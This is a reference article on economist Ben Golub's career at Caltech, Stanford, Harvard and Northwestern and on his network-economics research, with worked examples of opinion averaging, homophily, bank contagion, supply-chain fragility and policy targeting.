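# Ben Golub: career, research on networks, and public work on AI

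## Who is Ben Golub, and how did the career run from Caltech to Northwestern?

Benjamin (Ben) Golub is an American economist and a professor at Northwestern University in Evanston, Illinois. His main post is in economics, with a courtesy appointment in computer science. Most of his papers are in network economics, the study of how the pattern of links among people, firms or banks affects economic outcomes. He also co-founded Refine, a company whose AI tool reads research papers and reports their errors. He presented Refine to other economists in *Modern AI for Economics Research* (2025), a Princeton webinar hosted by Markus' Academy.

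### Networks and the weight matrix

In the simplest textbook market, buyers and sellers respond to a price and need to know nothing about one another. Network models instead "focus on the details of who interacts with whom", as Golub wrote in *Research Statement* (2023). For example, how hard a student works may depend on a few particular classmates. Villagers judge a new technology partly by asking neighbors, and a bank that fails hurts the banks that have a stake in it.

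An everyday case is gossip about kitchenware. On a podcast, in the episode that Benzel and Fradkin titled *Ben Golub* (2025), Golub mentioned the question of whether to throw away black spatulas because they contain toxins. Few people can test a spatula, so most of them go by what their friends think. Suppose that three friends, Ana, Bo and Cy, each put a number from 0 to 100 on the chance that the spatulas are harmful. Bo talks to both of the others, but Ana and Cy never speak. A weight matrix is a table whose rows say how much attention each person pays to every other person, with an entry also for the person's own earlier view:

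| | to Ana | to Bo | to Cy |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Ana pays** | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |
| **Bo pays** | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| **Cy pays** | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 |

Each row adds up to 1. Ana starts at 80, Bo at 20 and Cy at 40, and each person's next opinion is the average of the current opinions, weighted by the numbers in their row. Ana moves to ½ × 80 + ½ × 20 = 50, Bo to ¼ × 80 + ½ × 20 + ¼ × 40 = 40, and Cy to ½ × 20 + ½ × 40 = 30. After another round they are at 45, 40 and 35, and over time all three converge to 40.

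The average of the three starting guesses is about 47. The friends end up lower because Bo began low and the other two both listen to Bo. The gap between Ana and Cy halves every round, from 40 to 20 to 10 to 5. That one half is an eigenvalue of the matrix, a number that measures how much the matrix stretches or shrinks a particular pattern each time it is applied. So the table of who listens to whom determines both where the group ends up and how fast it gets there. An economist can use a similar table, with banks in place of friends and financial stakes in place of attention, to follow the damage from a bankruptcy.

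### Caltech, Jackson and the Stanford doctorate

Golub studied mathematics at the California Institute of Technology (Caltech) and received a B.S. in 2007, according to a January 2023 curriculum vitae (CV) (Golub, 2023). The mathematics department awarded Golub its Morgan Ward Prize in 2005. Golub was also working on economics before graduating. The first version of a paper with R. Preston McAfee about how firms deal with queues of projects is dated May 2006 on Golub's website.

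That summer Golub, then a research intern, met Matthew O. Jackson, the economist who became his doctoral adviser and later wrote a standard graduate text on networks. They had little time together because Jackson, who had taught at Caltech since 1997, moved to Stanford in 2006. Golub told Benzel and Fradkin that Jackson was not really free to take on a student but did so anyway, and that they began their first papers on social learning "right then". They studied the averaging rule that the three friends follow above, which Golub, like many others, had come up with independently. Economists call it DeGroot updating, after a 1974 paper by Morris DeGroot. By 14 January 2007, while Golub was still an undergraduate, he and Jackson had a first version of their study of when such averaging leads a crowd to the truth.

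Golub then also went to Stanford, but to the Graduate School of Business, where Jackson had earned his own doctorate in 1988. Jackson's post was in the economics department. A National Science Foundation (NSF) fellowship supported Golub from 2007 to 2011.

In December 2025, Golub told Benzel and Fradkin that Jackson, his adviser, was very encouraging about research but almost never explained how to do it. "I learned by apprenticeship", he said. Jackson was open to writing papers together, and Golub watched how Jackson worked. Otherwise, Jackson usually left students alone. Golub understood this better after hearing about Jackson's own adviser, the finance economist Darrell Duffie. When Jackson brought him a thesis, Duffie said it was interesting and good, which was more or less all the supervision he gave, although the two had been writing other papers together.

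This is one grateful former student's memory after nearly twenty years, but the publication lists support it. Jackson published two papers with Duffie, in 1989 and 1990, soon after finishing his doctorate. Golub and Jackson published five papers as a pair between 2010 and 2012. Golub said on the podcast that he was especially fond of eigenvalues, and he thought Jackson was the better social scientist because Jackson had no such attachment and used whatever tool fit.

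Golub's 2011 dissertation, *Essays on economic networks*, studies how people invest in things that benefit others and how they repeatedly revise their beliefs or behavior after watching their neighbors. Golub tied both processes to the eigenvalues of the network. The first essay came from joint work with Matthew Elliott, another of Jackson's students. Jackson, Andrzej Skrzypacz and Robert B. Wilson made up the committee.

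Sources disagree about the year of Golub's doctorate. His CV gives 2012, but Jackson's list of former students gives 2011, as does the Joint Center for History and Economics, which ran a fellowship Golub held at Harvard. That fellowship began in 2011, and Stanford's library catalogs the thesis under 2011, with a copyright of the same year. Golub most likely finished the thesis in 2011 and formally received the degree in 2012, so this reference uses those dates.

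### Harvard and Northwestern

From 2011 to 2013 Golub was a Prize Fellow in Economics, History, and Politics, a post at Harvard and at J-PAL, the poverty research laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). A center for development economics is an unusual place for a theorist to start, but it suited his interest in social networks. The Joint Center for History and Economics, describing his interests, wrote that informal social ties in poor countries often stand in for missing formal institutions. Golub later ran field experiments in India with development economists. From 2013 to 2015 he was a Junior Fellow of Harvard's Society of Fellows, which gives young scholars time for their own research.

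Golub joined Harvard's economics faculty as an assistant professor in July 2015 and became an associate professor in July 2019, with a visiting year at the University of Pennsylvania in 2017–18. Much of his teaching, to both undergraduates and graduate students, was on networks. In 2015 he began helping to organize an annual NSF-funded conference on network science in economics. The Barcelona School of Economics quoted Salvador Barberà, a Barcelona economist on a prize committee that chose Golub, as saying, "He has grown where the field was growing" (*Benjamin Golub delivers Calvó-Armengol Prize Lecture in Barcelona*, 2021).

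Golub moved from Harvard to Northwestern in January 2021, although his May 2022 CV, which gives only years, puts the start in 2020 (Golub 2022). His January 2023 CV ends the Harvard post in December 2020 and begins the Northwestern one the next month. The teaching record confirms the later date, since he taught his last Harvard class over Zoom in the fall of 2020 and his first Northwestern course in the spring of 2021. He arrived as an associate professor in both economics and computer science. The computer science post became a courtesy appointment in September 2022, and he became a full professor in January 2023.

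In March 2024 Golub was visiting Stanford, according to the host's introduction in *Markus Academy Ben Golub Transcript* (2024), but remained on Northwestern's faculty. Although he had founded a company, Northwestern's *Faculty* page still listed him as a professor of economics in September 2026. The department's *2026 Job Market Candidates* also lists him as one of its two placement directors, who help new PhDs find jobs.

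### What the honors reward

Golub's first major prize came in 2012, when Golub and Elliott shared the Aliprantis Prize, which the Society for the Advancement of Economic Theory gives for work by a recent PhD. The winning paper, "A Network Centrality Approach to Public Goods", was on the subject of the thesis's first essay. The *Journal of Political Economy* did not publish their work on this until 2019, under a slightly shorter title. That year Golub also began an NSF CAREER grant, which funds future research by faculty early in their careers. The grant, titled "Strategic Behavior, Beliefs, and Interventions in Networks", ran until 2023.

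Golub won the Calvó-Armengol Prize for 2020. The Barcelona School of Economics and the government of Andorra give the €30,000 prize every two years to a social scientist aged 40 or under for contributions to the understanding of social interaction, according to the school's *Calvó-Armengol Prize International Prize in Economics*. It honors Antoni Calvó-Armengol, an Andorran network theorist who died in 2007 at 37. Earlier winners include Esther Duflo and Raj Chetty. The committee praised Golub as a theorist whose questions always have a practical motive and who also uses statistics and experiments, according to the school's *6th Calvó-Armengol Prize to be awarded to Benjamin Golub*.

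Jackson had chaired the selection committee since 2010, but he and Duflo both withdrew once they had seen the nominees, and the other four members made the choice. The school had planned the ceremony for spring 2020 but held it in Andorra on 8 November 2021, with a lecture in Barcelona the next day. By then Golub had changed universities, which is why the school's announcement lists him at Harvard and its list of laureates has him at Northwestern.

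The *American Economic Review*, one of the leading journals in economics, gave Golub its Excellence in Refereeing Award six times, every year from 2013 to 2017 and again in 2019. Referees read papers that other people have submitted and report to the editor on whether the work is sound. Refine, which came later, is meant to help with this skilled work.

The Game Theory Society named Golub the Shapley lecturer for its seventh world congress, in Beijing in 2024. The society holds the congress every four years and invites a distinguished game theorist aged 40 or under to give the lecture. It is named after Lloyd Shapley, a pioneer of game theory, which studies how people act when the result depends on what others do. Golub's CV of January 2023 lists the lecture as planned for 2024, and the society also lists him among past lecturers in its *2028 World Congress, Stony Brook, July 17-21*. For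 an earlier congress, the society noted that a colleague had delivered a lecture in the honoree's place. Golub's entry has no such note, so he probably gave the lecture himself.

### Coauthors and students

Golub rarely publishes alone. Jackson and Elliott each coauthored seven of the papers on Golub's website, counting unpublished ones, and Golub has written with several other people repeatedly over many years. The table gives the years of joint papers.

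| Who | Tie to Golub | Subject | Years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matthew O. Jackson | Doctoral adviser | Social learning, homophily (people's tendency to link with others like themselves), bank failures | 2010–2024 |
| Matthew Elliott | Fellow student at Stanford | Public goods, bank failures, supply chains | 2014–2023 |
| Arun Chandrasekhar, Emily Breza, Abhijit Banerjee | Coauthors | How information spreads, with experiments in India | 2019–2024 |
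| Andrea Galeotti, Sanjeev Goyal | Coauthors | Whom a policy should target | 2020–2026 |
| Stephen Morris | Coauthor | What people expect others to expect | 2017 |
| Evan Sadler | Postdoc at Harvard, 2014–17 | Social learning, how people choose their links | 2016–2025 |
| Krishna Dasaratha | Doctoral student at Harvard, 2015–21 | Learning about a changing world, pay in teams | 2018–2024 |
| Nir Hak | Doctoral student at Harvard, 2016–20 | Learning about a changing world | 2018–2023 |
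| Eduard Talamàs | Doctoral student at Harvard, 2015–17, then postdoc | Policy in markets with powerful firms | 2026 |

Most of these former students and postdocs went on to faculty jobs: Sadler at Columbia, Dasaratha at Boston University and Talamàs at IESE in Barcelona. Hak went to Uber. Golub also advised Kevin He, who went to the University of Pennsylvania, and Ryota Iijima, who went to Yale.

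Golub seems to have adopted Jackson's practice of writing papers with students. Two Northwestern doctoral students, Anant Shah and Vasu Chaudhary, had become his coauthors by 2024. Golub also coauthored a 2021 paper about disagreement in networks with Rithvik Rao, whose senior thesis he advised at Harvard. Rao was then at about the same stage as Golub had been in 2006.

Golub's more recent collaborations lean toward AI. In February 2026, he and two Northwestern colleagues, Annie Liang and Marciano Siniscalchi, produced a paper on how well AI can write game-theory questions, which appears in the university's *faculty publications*. Golub founded Refine with Yann Calvó López, with whom he also wrote a commentary on American supply chains for the Brookings Institution.

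## When does a crowd that averages its friends' opinions find the truth?

Ana, Bo and Cy, the three friends with the black spatulas, all end up at 40, but averaging doesn't guarantee that 40 is right. In their first papers together, Golub and Jackson worked out when a large group whose members average their friends' opinions comes close to the truth, and how long the group takes to agree.

### The averaging rule

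Let p(t) be the list of everyone's opinions after t rounds of talk, and let T be the weight matrix. DeGroot updating is then p(t+1) = T p(t). T stays the same from round to round, so people never reconsider whom they trust. In *Naïve Learning in Social Networks and the Wisdom of Crowds*, Golub and Jackson (2010) list precursors from as early as the 1950s to DeGroot's paper.

In the first round, if each friend has an independent estimate, it is best to average the estimates, with more weight on the friends who know more. The problem arises in the second round, when Ana averages an opinion of 50 with Bo's 40. Bo reached 40 partly by listening to Ana's starting 80, so Ana is counting that 80 twice. A careful statistician would correct for the repetition, but people who follow DeGroot's rule do not, which is why Golub and Jackson call them naive.

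Such a group will reach agreement from any starting opinions if everyone listens to everyone else, directly or through other people, and opinions do not cycle. While people disagree, someone with the lowest opinion listens to someone with a higher one, and someone with the highest listens to someone with a lower one, so the extremes move closer together. Opinions can cycle if, for example, two people each adopt the other's view and so keep swapping opinions forever. In a connected group, this cannot happen if at least one person gives some weight to their own current view.

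### Influence

The consensus is a weighted average of people's initial opinions, where each person's weight is their influence. Ana and Cy each have an influence of ¼ and Bo has ½, so the consensus is ¼ × 80 + ½ × 20 + ¼ × 40 = 40.

To find these numbers for any group, we can write the influences as a row s, so that the consensus is s p(0). After everyone talks once, their opinions are T p(0), but they still converge to the same consensus, so s T p(0) = s p(0). Because this must hold for any starting opinions, sT = s. This makes s an eigenvector of T with eigenvalue 1, meaning that T leaves it unchanged.

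People get their influence from those who listen to them. Bo receives half of Ana's 1/4, half of Cy's 1/4 and half of Bo's own 1/2, which adds up to 1/2 again. Google's PageRank, which ranks web pages by the links they receive from other highly ranked pages, uses nearly the same calculation. When all attention in a group is mutual and people divide theirs equally among their friends, a person's influence is simply proportional to their number of friends.

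### When the crowd is wise

Golub and Jackson assumed that there is a true value and that each person starts with an independent guess, which is right on average but contains some random error. They called a society wise if its consensus gets arbitrarily close to the truth as the society grows. They proved that a society is wise if and only if the influence of its most influential member shrinks to zero as the society grows.

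If every starting guess has the same error variance (the average squared error), the variance of the consensus is that number multiplied by the sum of the squared influences. Because the influences add up to 1, this sum lies between the square of the largest influence and the largest influence itself. The error therefore shrinks to zero exactly when the largest influence does. Golub and Jackson's proof also covers people whose guesses differ in quality, as long as nobody starts out almost perfectly informed.

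A hub shows how a crowd can fail this test. Suppose that a hub and n other people each keep half their weight on themselves. The others give their remaining half to the hub, and the hub spreads its remaining half evenly over them. If the hub's influence is h, then sT = s requires h = ½h + ½(1 − h), so h is 1/2 however large n is. The others share the remaining half, with 1/(2n) each. The variance of the consensus is therefore 1/4 + 1/(4n), counting one person's error variance as 1:

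| Other people (n) | Variance of the consensus | Variance of a plain average of everyone |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.275 | 0.091 |
| 100 | 0.253 | 0.010 |
| 10,000 | 0.250 | 0.0001 |

With 100 people besides the hub, the group's typical error is about five times what it would be if someone averaged all 101 guesses directly. Adding more people barely reduces the error, because half of the hub's own mistake always remains in the group's final estimate.

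The hub's influence depends on how the weight others put on it compares with the weight it puts on them. If the others give the hub a share a of their attention and the hub gives them a share b of its own, the hub's influence is a/(a + b). Even when both shares are only 1%, its influence is 50%. If the others give 10% and the hub gives 1%, it is 91%. Golub made the same point to Benzel and Fradkin about stubborn people, who can dominate a group even if they listen to others a little. He thought this was usually bad, unless the stubborn person is very well informed. On the podcast, the same concern came up about large language models (LLMs), which very many people now consult.

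A small group can keep a society from finding the truth, just as a single hub can. Golub and Jackson call a group prominent if everyone outside it gives it at least some minimum share of attention, directly or through other people. They proved that a society cannot be wise if a group of limited size stays prominent as the society grows. Suppose the truth is 0, the members of the prominent group start at 1 and everyone else starts at 0. If the others give the group at least 10% of their attention directly, they are all at 0.1 or higher after one round. Only the group could then lead them back to 0, but a group with enough influence to do that would also have had enough at the start to lead them away from 0 permanently.

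Wisdom can fail even when no one has the whole society's attention. In one of Golub and Jackson's examples, people stand in a line, and each gives most of their attention to the person in front and the rest to the person behind. The first person, who has no one in front, keeps the larger share for their own opinion. If that share is 3/4, the first person has about 2/3 of all the influence in a long line, although only one other person listens to them directly. Golub and Jackson therefore gave two conditions that together guarantee wisdom: no small group receives vastly more attention than it gives, and none ignores nearly all of the rest of society.

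These results are more hopeful than much of the earlier work on naive learning, in which the crowd reached the truth only if the weights were exactly right. But they depend on independent starting guesses. If everyone has read the same false report, no pattern of friendships will remove the error. The results also assume that everyone starts with a guess, whereas *Naive Learning with Uninformed Agents* (2016) lets many people start with no information. An informed person's guess then counts roughly in proportion to how much of the network is closer to that person than to any other informed person. The consensus may then reflect only some of the available information, even in networks that would otherwise be wise.

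Economists had already studied herding, a different way for crowds to go wrong, in which people choose one after another and see what earlier people chose. Suppose two people in a row pick the same accountant, each on a private hunch. A third person whose own hunch favors another accountant may reasonably decide that two hunches outweigh one and follow them. Everyone later can reason the same way, so the crowd may settle on the worse accountant without most people's hunches ever being revealed. Golub told Benzel and Fradkin that society would learn much more if the first hundred people had to decide alone, but none of them has a reason to volunteer. Under DeGroot updating, everyone shares their first guess, but a few guesses can count for too much, so the shape of the network matters far more than in the usual herding models.

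### How long agreement takes

A group can agree quickly and be wrong. If everyone listens only to one person, they agree after a single round on whatever that person initially thought. If everyone puts 99% of their weight on their own opinion and spreads the rest evenly among the others, a large society will get close to the truth, but very slowly.

Disagreements over facts can last for years. In one poll from October 2004, 47% of Republicans but only 9% of Democrats believed that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction just before the 2003 invasion. By March 2006 the figures had fallen only to 41% and 7%. Golub and Jackson (2011) used these polls to motivate their study of homophily, the tendency of people to link with others like themselves, in *How Homophily Affects the Speed of Learning and Best-Response Dynamics*.

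Suppose two groups of equal size have average opinions A and B, and members of each group give a share q of their weight to their own group and the rest to the other. After one round of averaging, the groups' averages are qA + (1 − q)B and (1 − q)A + qB. The gap between them is now 2q − 1 times what it was, and this multiplier is the second-largest eigenvalue. The largest is always 1, because averaging doesn't change opinions that already agree. At q = 0.9, the gap shrinks by 20% each round and falls to 1% of its original size in about 21 rounds. At q = 0.99, it shrinks by 2% each round and takes about 228 rounds to fall that far.

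Golub and Jackson extended this to any number of groups, of any sizes. They measured homophily by h, the second-largest eigenvalue of a table showing how each group's links are divided among the groups. In a large random network of n people, the time to reach consensus is about log n / log(1/h), and this estimate is very likely to be within a factor of two of the true time. For a given h, going from a thousand people to a million only doubles the estimate.

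Once people have enough friends to connect the network, having more hardly affects how quickly their opinions converge. If everyone doubles their number of friends but keeps the same mix of groups, each group still gets the same share of everyone's attention. A virus, by contrast, spreads faster when people have more friends, because one infected friend is enough to pass it on. Homophily does not affect how fast it spreads.

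Slow agreement between groups can also make a vote held after a little talk turn out worse than one held immediately. Golub and Jackson considered a society that votes on a policy after its members have talked. Suppose 27 of the 60 people in a majority group initially favor the better policy, as do 30 of the 40 in a minority group. If they vote immediately, the better policy wins 57 to 43. If each group first settles on its own average, all 60 members of the majority lean the wrong way, and the better policy loses. More conversation between the groups eventually fixes this. If everyone has the same number of friends, it takes three rounds when h is 0.8 and 27 when h is 0.98.

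In *Does Homophily Predict Consensus Times?*, Golub and Jackson (2012) tested the theory on real friendships, using a 1994–95 survey of American high schools. Students had named up to five male and five female friends, and Golub and Jackson linked two students if either had named the other, which produced 82 networks with 48,065 students in all. They simulated DeGroot updating on each network, looking for the starting opinions that would take longest to settle. Then they compared how fast those opinions settled with the school's homophily by grade, sex and race.

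Homophily accounted for a little over half of the differences between schools in how fast they reached consensus (an R² of 0.525), which is a lot for a measure based on three simple facts about each student. A cruder measure based on grade alone accounted for about a quarter. Agreement took longer in schools with more homophily, but on the scale that Golub and Jackson used, the effect was less than half as strong as the formula predicts. Their explanation is that students also sort themselves in ways that the survey missed. They had to leave out two schools where consensus took thousands of rounds, too many to compute precisely, although very slow schools are an important case for a theory of slowness. Because the opinions were simulated, the test supports their model of friendship but cannot show whether students average their friends' opinions.

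### Are people really this naive?

Many economists dislike the DeGroot rule because it treats people as simple machines. Golub and Jackson defended it partly on practical grounds. The alternative is to model people as Bayesians, who use the laws of probability to draw the best possible conclusion from everything they see. In a large network whose structure people do not fully know, that would take an enormous amount of calculation.

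In *Social Learning in a Dynamic Environment* (2018), Dasaratha, Golub and Hak instead assumed that everyone is fully rational. They also let the truth change over time, as demand for a crop does from season to season. In each period, people receive a new, noisy signal about the current state and see their neighbors' recent estimates. Each person makes the best use of this information, given how everyone else uses theirs. In the long run, each person's estimate is a weighted sum of the new signal and the neighbors' estimates, with weights that stay fixed. So fixed weights, which seem mechanical in DeGroot's rule, can also come from careful reasoning.

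The weights can be very different, however. Dasaratha and colleagues explain this with an example about the news. Many media outlets hear from the same source, do some reporting of their own and publish an estimate that mixes the two. Suppose the truth is 50 and the source says 60. If every outlet gives its own reporting a weight of 0.8 and the source 0.2, the outlets' reporting errors cancel out and the average published estimate is 52. Reading more outlets will not remove the remaining error, because they all share the source's mistake.

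Now suppose that half of the outlets know less and give their own reporting a weight of only 0.4. Their stories average 56. A reader who knows both weights can recover the truth by calculating (3 × 52 − 56) / 2 = 50. The less informed outlets make this possible, but only because the reader gives their stories a negative weight. In a changing world, old news has the same effect as the source's mistake. People need neighbors with different kinds of information to separate what is new from what everyone has been repeating.

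Dasaratha and colleagues found that rational people can learn almost as well as is possible if they have enough neighbors at each level of signal quality. If everyone's signals are equally good, learning falls short and can be very poor, so giving everyone better information can make learning worse if it removes the differences in quality. According to the abstract on Golub's website, the final version (2023) also finds that a person's influence depends much more on the quality of their information than on how many neighbors they have.

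This only partly answers the objection. Rational people might use fixed weights, but they would need to know a great deal about who listens to whom and how well informed each person is. Dasaratha and colleagues also showed that people who ignore these connections do worse than they could. Experiments are needed to find out how people actually learn.

In *Testing Models of Social Learning on Networks*, Chandrasekhar, Larreguy and Xandri (2020) ran one experiment with 665 Indian villagers and another with 350 university students in Mexico City. They put people into networks of seven and gave each person a private clue about which of two possibilities was true. The players then guessed repeatedly, seeing only their neighbors' previous guesses. A Bayesian would work out where those guesses came from, while a DeGroot learner would go with the majority. The researchers estimated that 10% of the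 villagers and 50% of the students were Bayesian. These estimates are rough, and the usual margin of error for the students runs from about 14% to 86%.

The guesses show the difference more directly. Some networks contained a "clan", a group whose members each had more links inside the group than outside it. When a clan agreed on a wrong answer that Bayesians would have given up, the villagers stuck with it 94.6% of the time and the students 30.3% of the time. Another comparison, of how often people copied a neighbor who could see everything they could, needs more care because *A Comment on "Testing Models of Social Learning on Networks"*, by Agranov, Gillen and Persitz, corrected the result about when a Bayesian should copy such a neighbor.

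The experiments support the idea that many people follow DeGroot's rule, but they also limit what one can conclude from the wisdom theorem. In Golub and Jackson's model, people tell each other exact numbers. The players in India and Mexico could only say which of two answers they favored, and when messages are that coarse, a clan can stay wrong forever, even in a large society where nobody has much influence. People may also be too slow to change their minds. *Behavioral and Structural Barriers to Information Aggregation in Networks* (Agranov, Gillen and Persitz, 2025) found that participants in laboratory experiments reacted too little to new information, even when everyone could see everyone else's guesses.

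### Interesting rather than true

By 2025 Golub had a more basic complaint about the model. He told Benzel and Fradkin that what people pass on depends much more on whether it is interesting or surprising than on whether it is true. Most listeners do not allow for this. His example was cow tipping, the supposed rural prank of pushing over a sleeping cow. Engineers have calculated that a person could hardly do it, but when Golub asked students how often it had happened in the past year, few said zero.

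Golub thinks that a belief like this spreads more like a virus than like an average. People either believe the story or they don't, and hearing it once may be enough to convince them. He had the impression, which he admitted was hard to check, that TikTok had made such stories spread much more powerfully. In DeGroot updating, the largest eigenvalue is always 1, so opinions never move outside the range where they started. For a rumor, though, the corresponding number is roughly how many new people each believer convinces. The story keeps spreading if that number is above 1 and dies out if it is below 1. A false story that people love to repeat can easily have a higher number than a dull correction.

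## What did Golub and coauthors find about banks, supply chains and policy?

Golub and several coauthors found that failures of banks and factories, like rumors, can have a threshold, where a small change decides whether the failures stay local or reach almost everyone. They also studied how a government could use the links between people or firms, and ran experiments in India on how information spreads.

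### Banks that own parts of one another

In *Financial Networks and Contagion* (2014), Elliott, Golub and Jackson studied how the failure of one organization, such as a bank, company or country, can bring down others. Each organization has its own assets and holds shares in some of the others. If an organization's value falls below a threshold, it fails and suddenly loses more value. For example, an airline that cannot pay for fuel has to ground its planes. The failed organization's part-owners share this extra loss, which may push some of them below their own thresholds and cause further failures.

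The paper's *Online Appendix* (2014) has an example of two organizations that each own half of the other. If both are banks with 90 in assets besides those stakes, each is worth 180 on paper, which is its own 90 plus half of the other's 180. Together they have only 180 in assets, so these values count every asset twice. Elliott and colleagues therefore measure a bank's value by what belongs to its outside shareholders, which here is half of 180, or 90. By this measure, a bank's value is two-thirds of its own assets plus one-third of the other bank's.

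Now suppose that a bank fails if its value drops below 75, and that failure destroys another 24 of its assets.

| Fall in North's assets | If the banks are separate | If each owns half of the other |
|---|---|---|
| 18 | North drops to 72 and fails | North drops to 78 and South to 84, and both survive |
| 30 | North drops to 60 and fails | North drops to 70 and fails, which takes South from 80 to 72, so South fails too |

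Shared ownership keeps North from failing after the smaller loss, but it makes both banks fail after the larger one. Elliott and colleagues call the depth of such ties integration. With more integration, each bank depends less on its own investments, so a first failure is less likely. But if one does happen, it is more likely to cause others.

Diversification is the number of partners among which a bank splits a given total exposure. Suppose every bank can absorb a loss of 3, and a bank with only one partner loses 8 if that partner fails. If the banks are all in pairs, a failure brings down one partner and goes no further. If each bank splits the same exposure between two partners, it loses 4 when one of them fails, which is still too much, and the banks may now form a long chain in which each failure causes the next. With ten partners, a bank loses only 0.8 when one fails, and it survives.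 The damage therefore first rises and then falls as banks diversify. The most dangerous economy has a moderate number of partners per bank and ties of moderate depth, which are deep enough to pass on a failure but not deep enough to prevent the first one.

In a 2012 draft of *Financial Networks and Contagion*, Elliott, Golub and Jackson also simulated a core of large banks with many small banks attached, much like the real market for loans between banks. When the large banks had weak ties to one another, a small bank's failure brought down only one large bank. With moderate ties the failures spread widely, and with strong ties the large banks could withstand the loss.

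The draft shows that regulators can't reliably protect the weakest bank by arranging for it to swap assets with other banks at fair prices, because any such swap makes that bank more likely to fail at some asset prices close to the current ones. To make a first failure less likely at all nearby prices, someone has to give the bank more than it pays for, which is a bailout. Other banks may be willing to do this to avoid their own losses, so a weak bank can gain bargaining power by making its failure more costly to them.

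Elliott and colleagues illustrated the model with data on European countries' holdings of one another's debt, soon after the European Commission stepped in to help Greece and Spain. The model fits government debt only approximately, because a country owes its creditors fixed sums, while the model treats every claim as a share of the debtor's value.

### Supply chains on a precipice

In *Supply Network Formation and Fragility* (2020), Elliott, Golub and Leduc studied firms that need custom-made parts. An Airbus A380 has millions of parts from more than a thousand companies, and Airbus cannot buy the engines off the shelf. A fire, a strike or a late shipment at one supplier can stop production at its customers, and then at their customers. Firms protect themselves by having several possible suppliers for each part and strengthening those relationships, for example by visiting a supplier's factory.

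Suppose that every firm needs m different inputs and has n possible suppliers for each. Each relationship works with probability x, and a share r of suppliers are able to produce. The chance that a particular supplier delivers is then xr, and the chance that all n suppliers of an input fail to deliver is (1 − xr)ⁿ. The firm can get that input with probability 1 − (1 − xr)ⁿ, and it needs all m inputs. In a very long supply chain, firms are in the same position as their suppliers, so the share able to produce must be the same for both:

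r = (1 − (1 − xr)ⁿ)ᵐ

With two inputs and two possible suppliers for each, the equation gives these results:

| Chance that a relationship works (x) | Share of firms able to produce (r) |
|---|---|
| 95% | 99% |
| 90% | 97% |
| 85% | 86% |
| 84% | 0% |

As x falls, the share of firms that can produce, r, declines gradually until x reaches about 84.4%, where r is still 79%. Just below that threshold, the only solution to the equation is r = 0, so production collapses. Elliott and colleagues call this drop a precipice. It occurs because firms need more than one input. If each firm needed a single input and had two possible suppliers, r would be (2x − 1)/x², which falls smoothly to zero as x falls to 50%.

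A planner choosing x for the whole economy would never choose a value near the precipice, because just above it, spending slightly more on relationships raises production so much that the extra spending is always worthwhile. But an individual firm has little reason to spend more, since much of the benefit goes to its customers and to their customers.

If relationships gradually become more expensive to maintain, firms spend less on them, and x falls toward the precipice. Near the precipice, suppliers become much less reliable, which gives each firm more reason to strengthen its own relationships. Firms that can still produce also earn more, because they have fewer competitors. These two effects keep x at the precipice over a range of costs. Elliott and colleagues proved this for firms that need at least three inputs, and their calculations suggest that it also holds for two. At the precipice,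 a slight weakening of all relationships at once, perhaps because credit is tighter or the commercial courts have a backlog, stops nearly all production if firms have no time to adjust.

There is good evidence that failures spread along supply chains. In March 2000 a fire at a Philips semiconductor plant cut off parts that Ericsson needed. Ericsson lost hundreds of millions of dollars in sales and later left the mobile phone business. Two strikes at General Motors parts plants in 1998 led 100 other parts plants and 26 assembly plants to shut down. But these were local accidents, which the economy in the model absorbs easily, so they cannot show whether a real economy is close to a precipice. Elliott and colleagues also cite a study by Barrot and Sauvagnat, which found that when a natural disaster hits a supplier, its customers' other suppliers suffer too. This supports one of the model's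 key assumptions, that firms cannot produce without every input.

### Whom should a policy target?

Suppose two students work on a project together, and each student's effort equals their own motivation plus 0.4 times the other's effort. Left alone, they work too little because neither considers how their effort helps the other. A formula in Golub's (2025) survey, *Spectral Methods in Microeconomics*, implies that the best possible outcome is up to 1.8 times as good as the one they reach by themselves.

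*Targeting Interventions in Networks* (Galeotti, Golub and Goyal, 2017) examines how a planner with a limited budget should change people's motivation in such cases. If a teacher raises both students' motivation by 1, each works 1 unit harder. Each then adds 0.4 in response to the other, then another 0.16, and so on, for a total of 1/(1 − 0.4) ≈ 1.67. If the teacher instead raises Maya's motivation by 1 and lowers Leo's by 1, their responses to each other partly offset these changes. Maya's effort rises by only 1 − 0.4 + 0.16 − … = 1/(1 + 0.4) ≈ 0.71, and Leo's falls by the same amount.

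These two patterns are enough to work out the effect of any other policy. Motivating only Maya, for example, is half of one pattern plus half of the other, so her effort rises by (1.67 + 0.71)/2 = 1.19 and Leo's by (1.67 − 0.71)/2 = 0.48.

Sometimes one person's effort discourages the other's. If one of two competing firms invests more, its rival may find investment less worthwhile. With a spillover of −0.4, the two multipliers swap:

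| | Push both up | Push one up and one down |
|---|---|---|
| Efforts encourage each other | 1.67 | 0.71 |
| Efforts discourage each other | 0.71 | 1.67 |

In Galeotti and colleagues' main example, total welfare is proportional to the sum of the squared efforts. If both players start with no motivation, the same budget therefore produces about 5.4 times as much welfare with the better pattern as with the worse one.

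A larger network has as many such patterns as people. Each pattern has an eigenvalue λ and a multiplier of 1/(1 − βλ), where β is the strength of the spillovers. For Maya and Leo, the eigenvalues are 1 and −1. If people want to put in more effort when their neighbors do, a planner with a large budget should push everyone in the same direction, and push hardest on the people with the most central positions. If people want to put in less effort when their neighbors put in more, the planner should sort them into two groups so that most neighbors are in opposite groups, then encourage one group and discourage the other. With a small budget, the best policy also depends on how motivated people already are.

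### What if the planner does not know the network?

Planners rarely know exactly who affects whom. An online marketplace with 10,000 products has 100 million possible effects of one product's price on another's sales, and small errors in estimating them can greatly distort the calculated result of a policy. *Robust Market Interventions* (Galeotti, Golub and colleagues, 2024) addresses this problem for markets of this kind. The *Journal of Political Economy* has accepted the paper, according to Golub's website.

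Golub and his coauthors considered an authority that can tax or subsidize products but has only noisy estimates of how prices affect demand. It can still look for broad patterns. For example, tennis rackets compete with one another, but cheaper rackets help sell tennis shoes. If a market has many categories that support one another in this way, the pattern's strength, measured by its eigenvalue, grows in proportion to the number of products, while the noise grows only with the square root of that number. Going from 100 products to 10,000 makes the pattern 100 times as strong but the noise only 10 times. The authority can then identify the pattern even if most of its individual estimates are poor.

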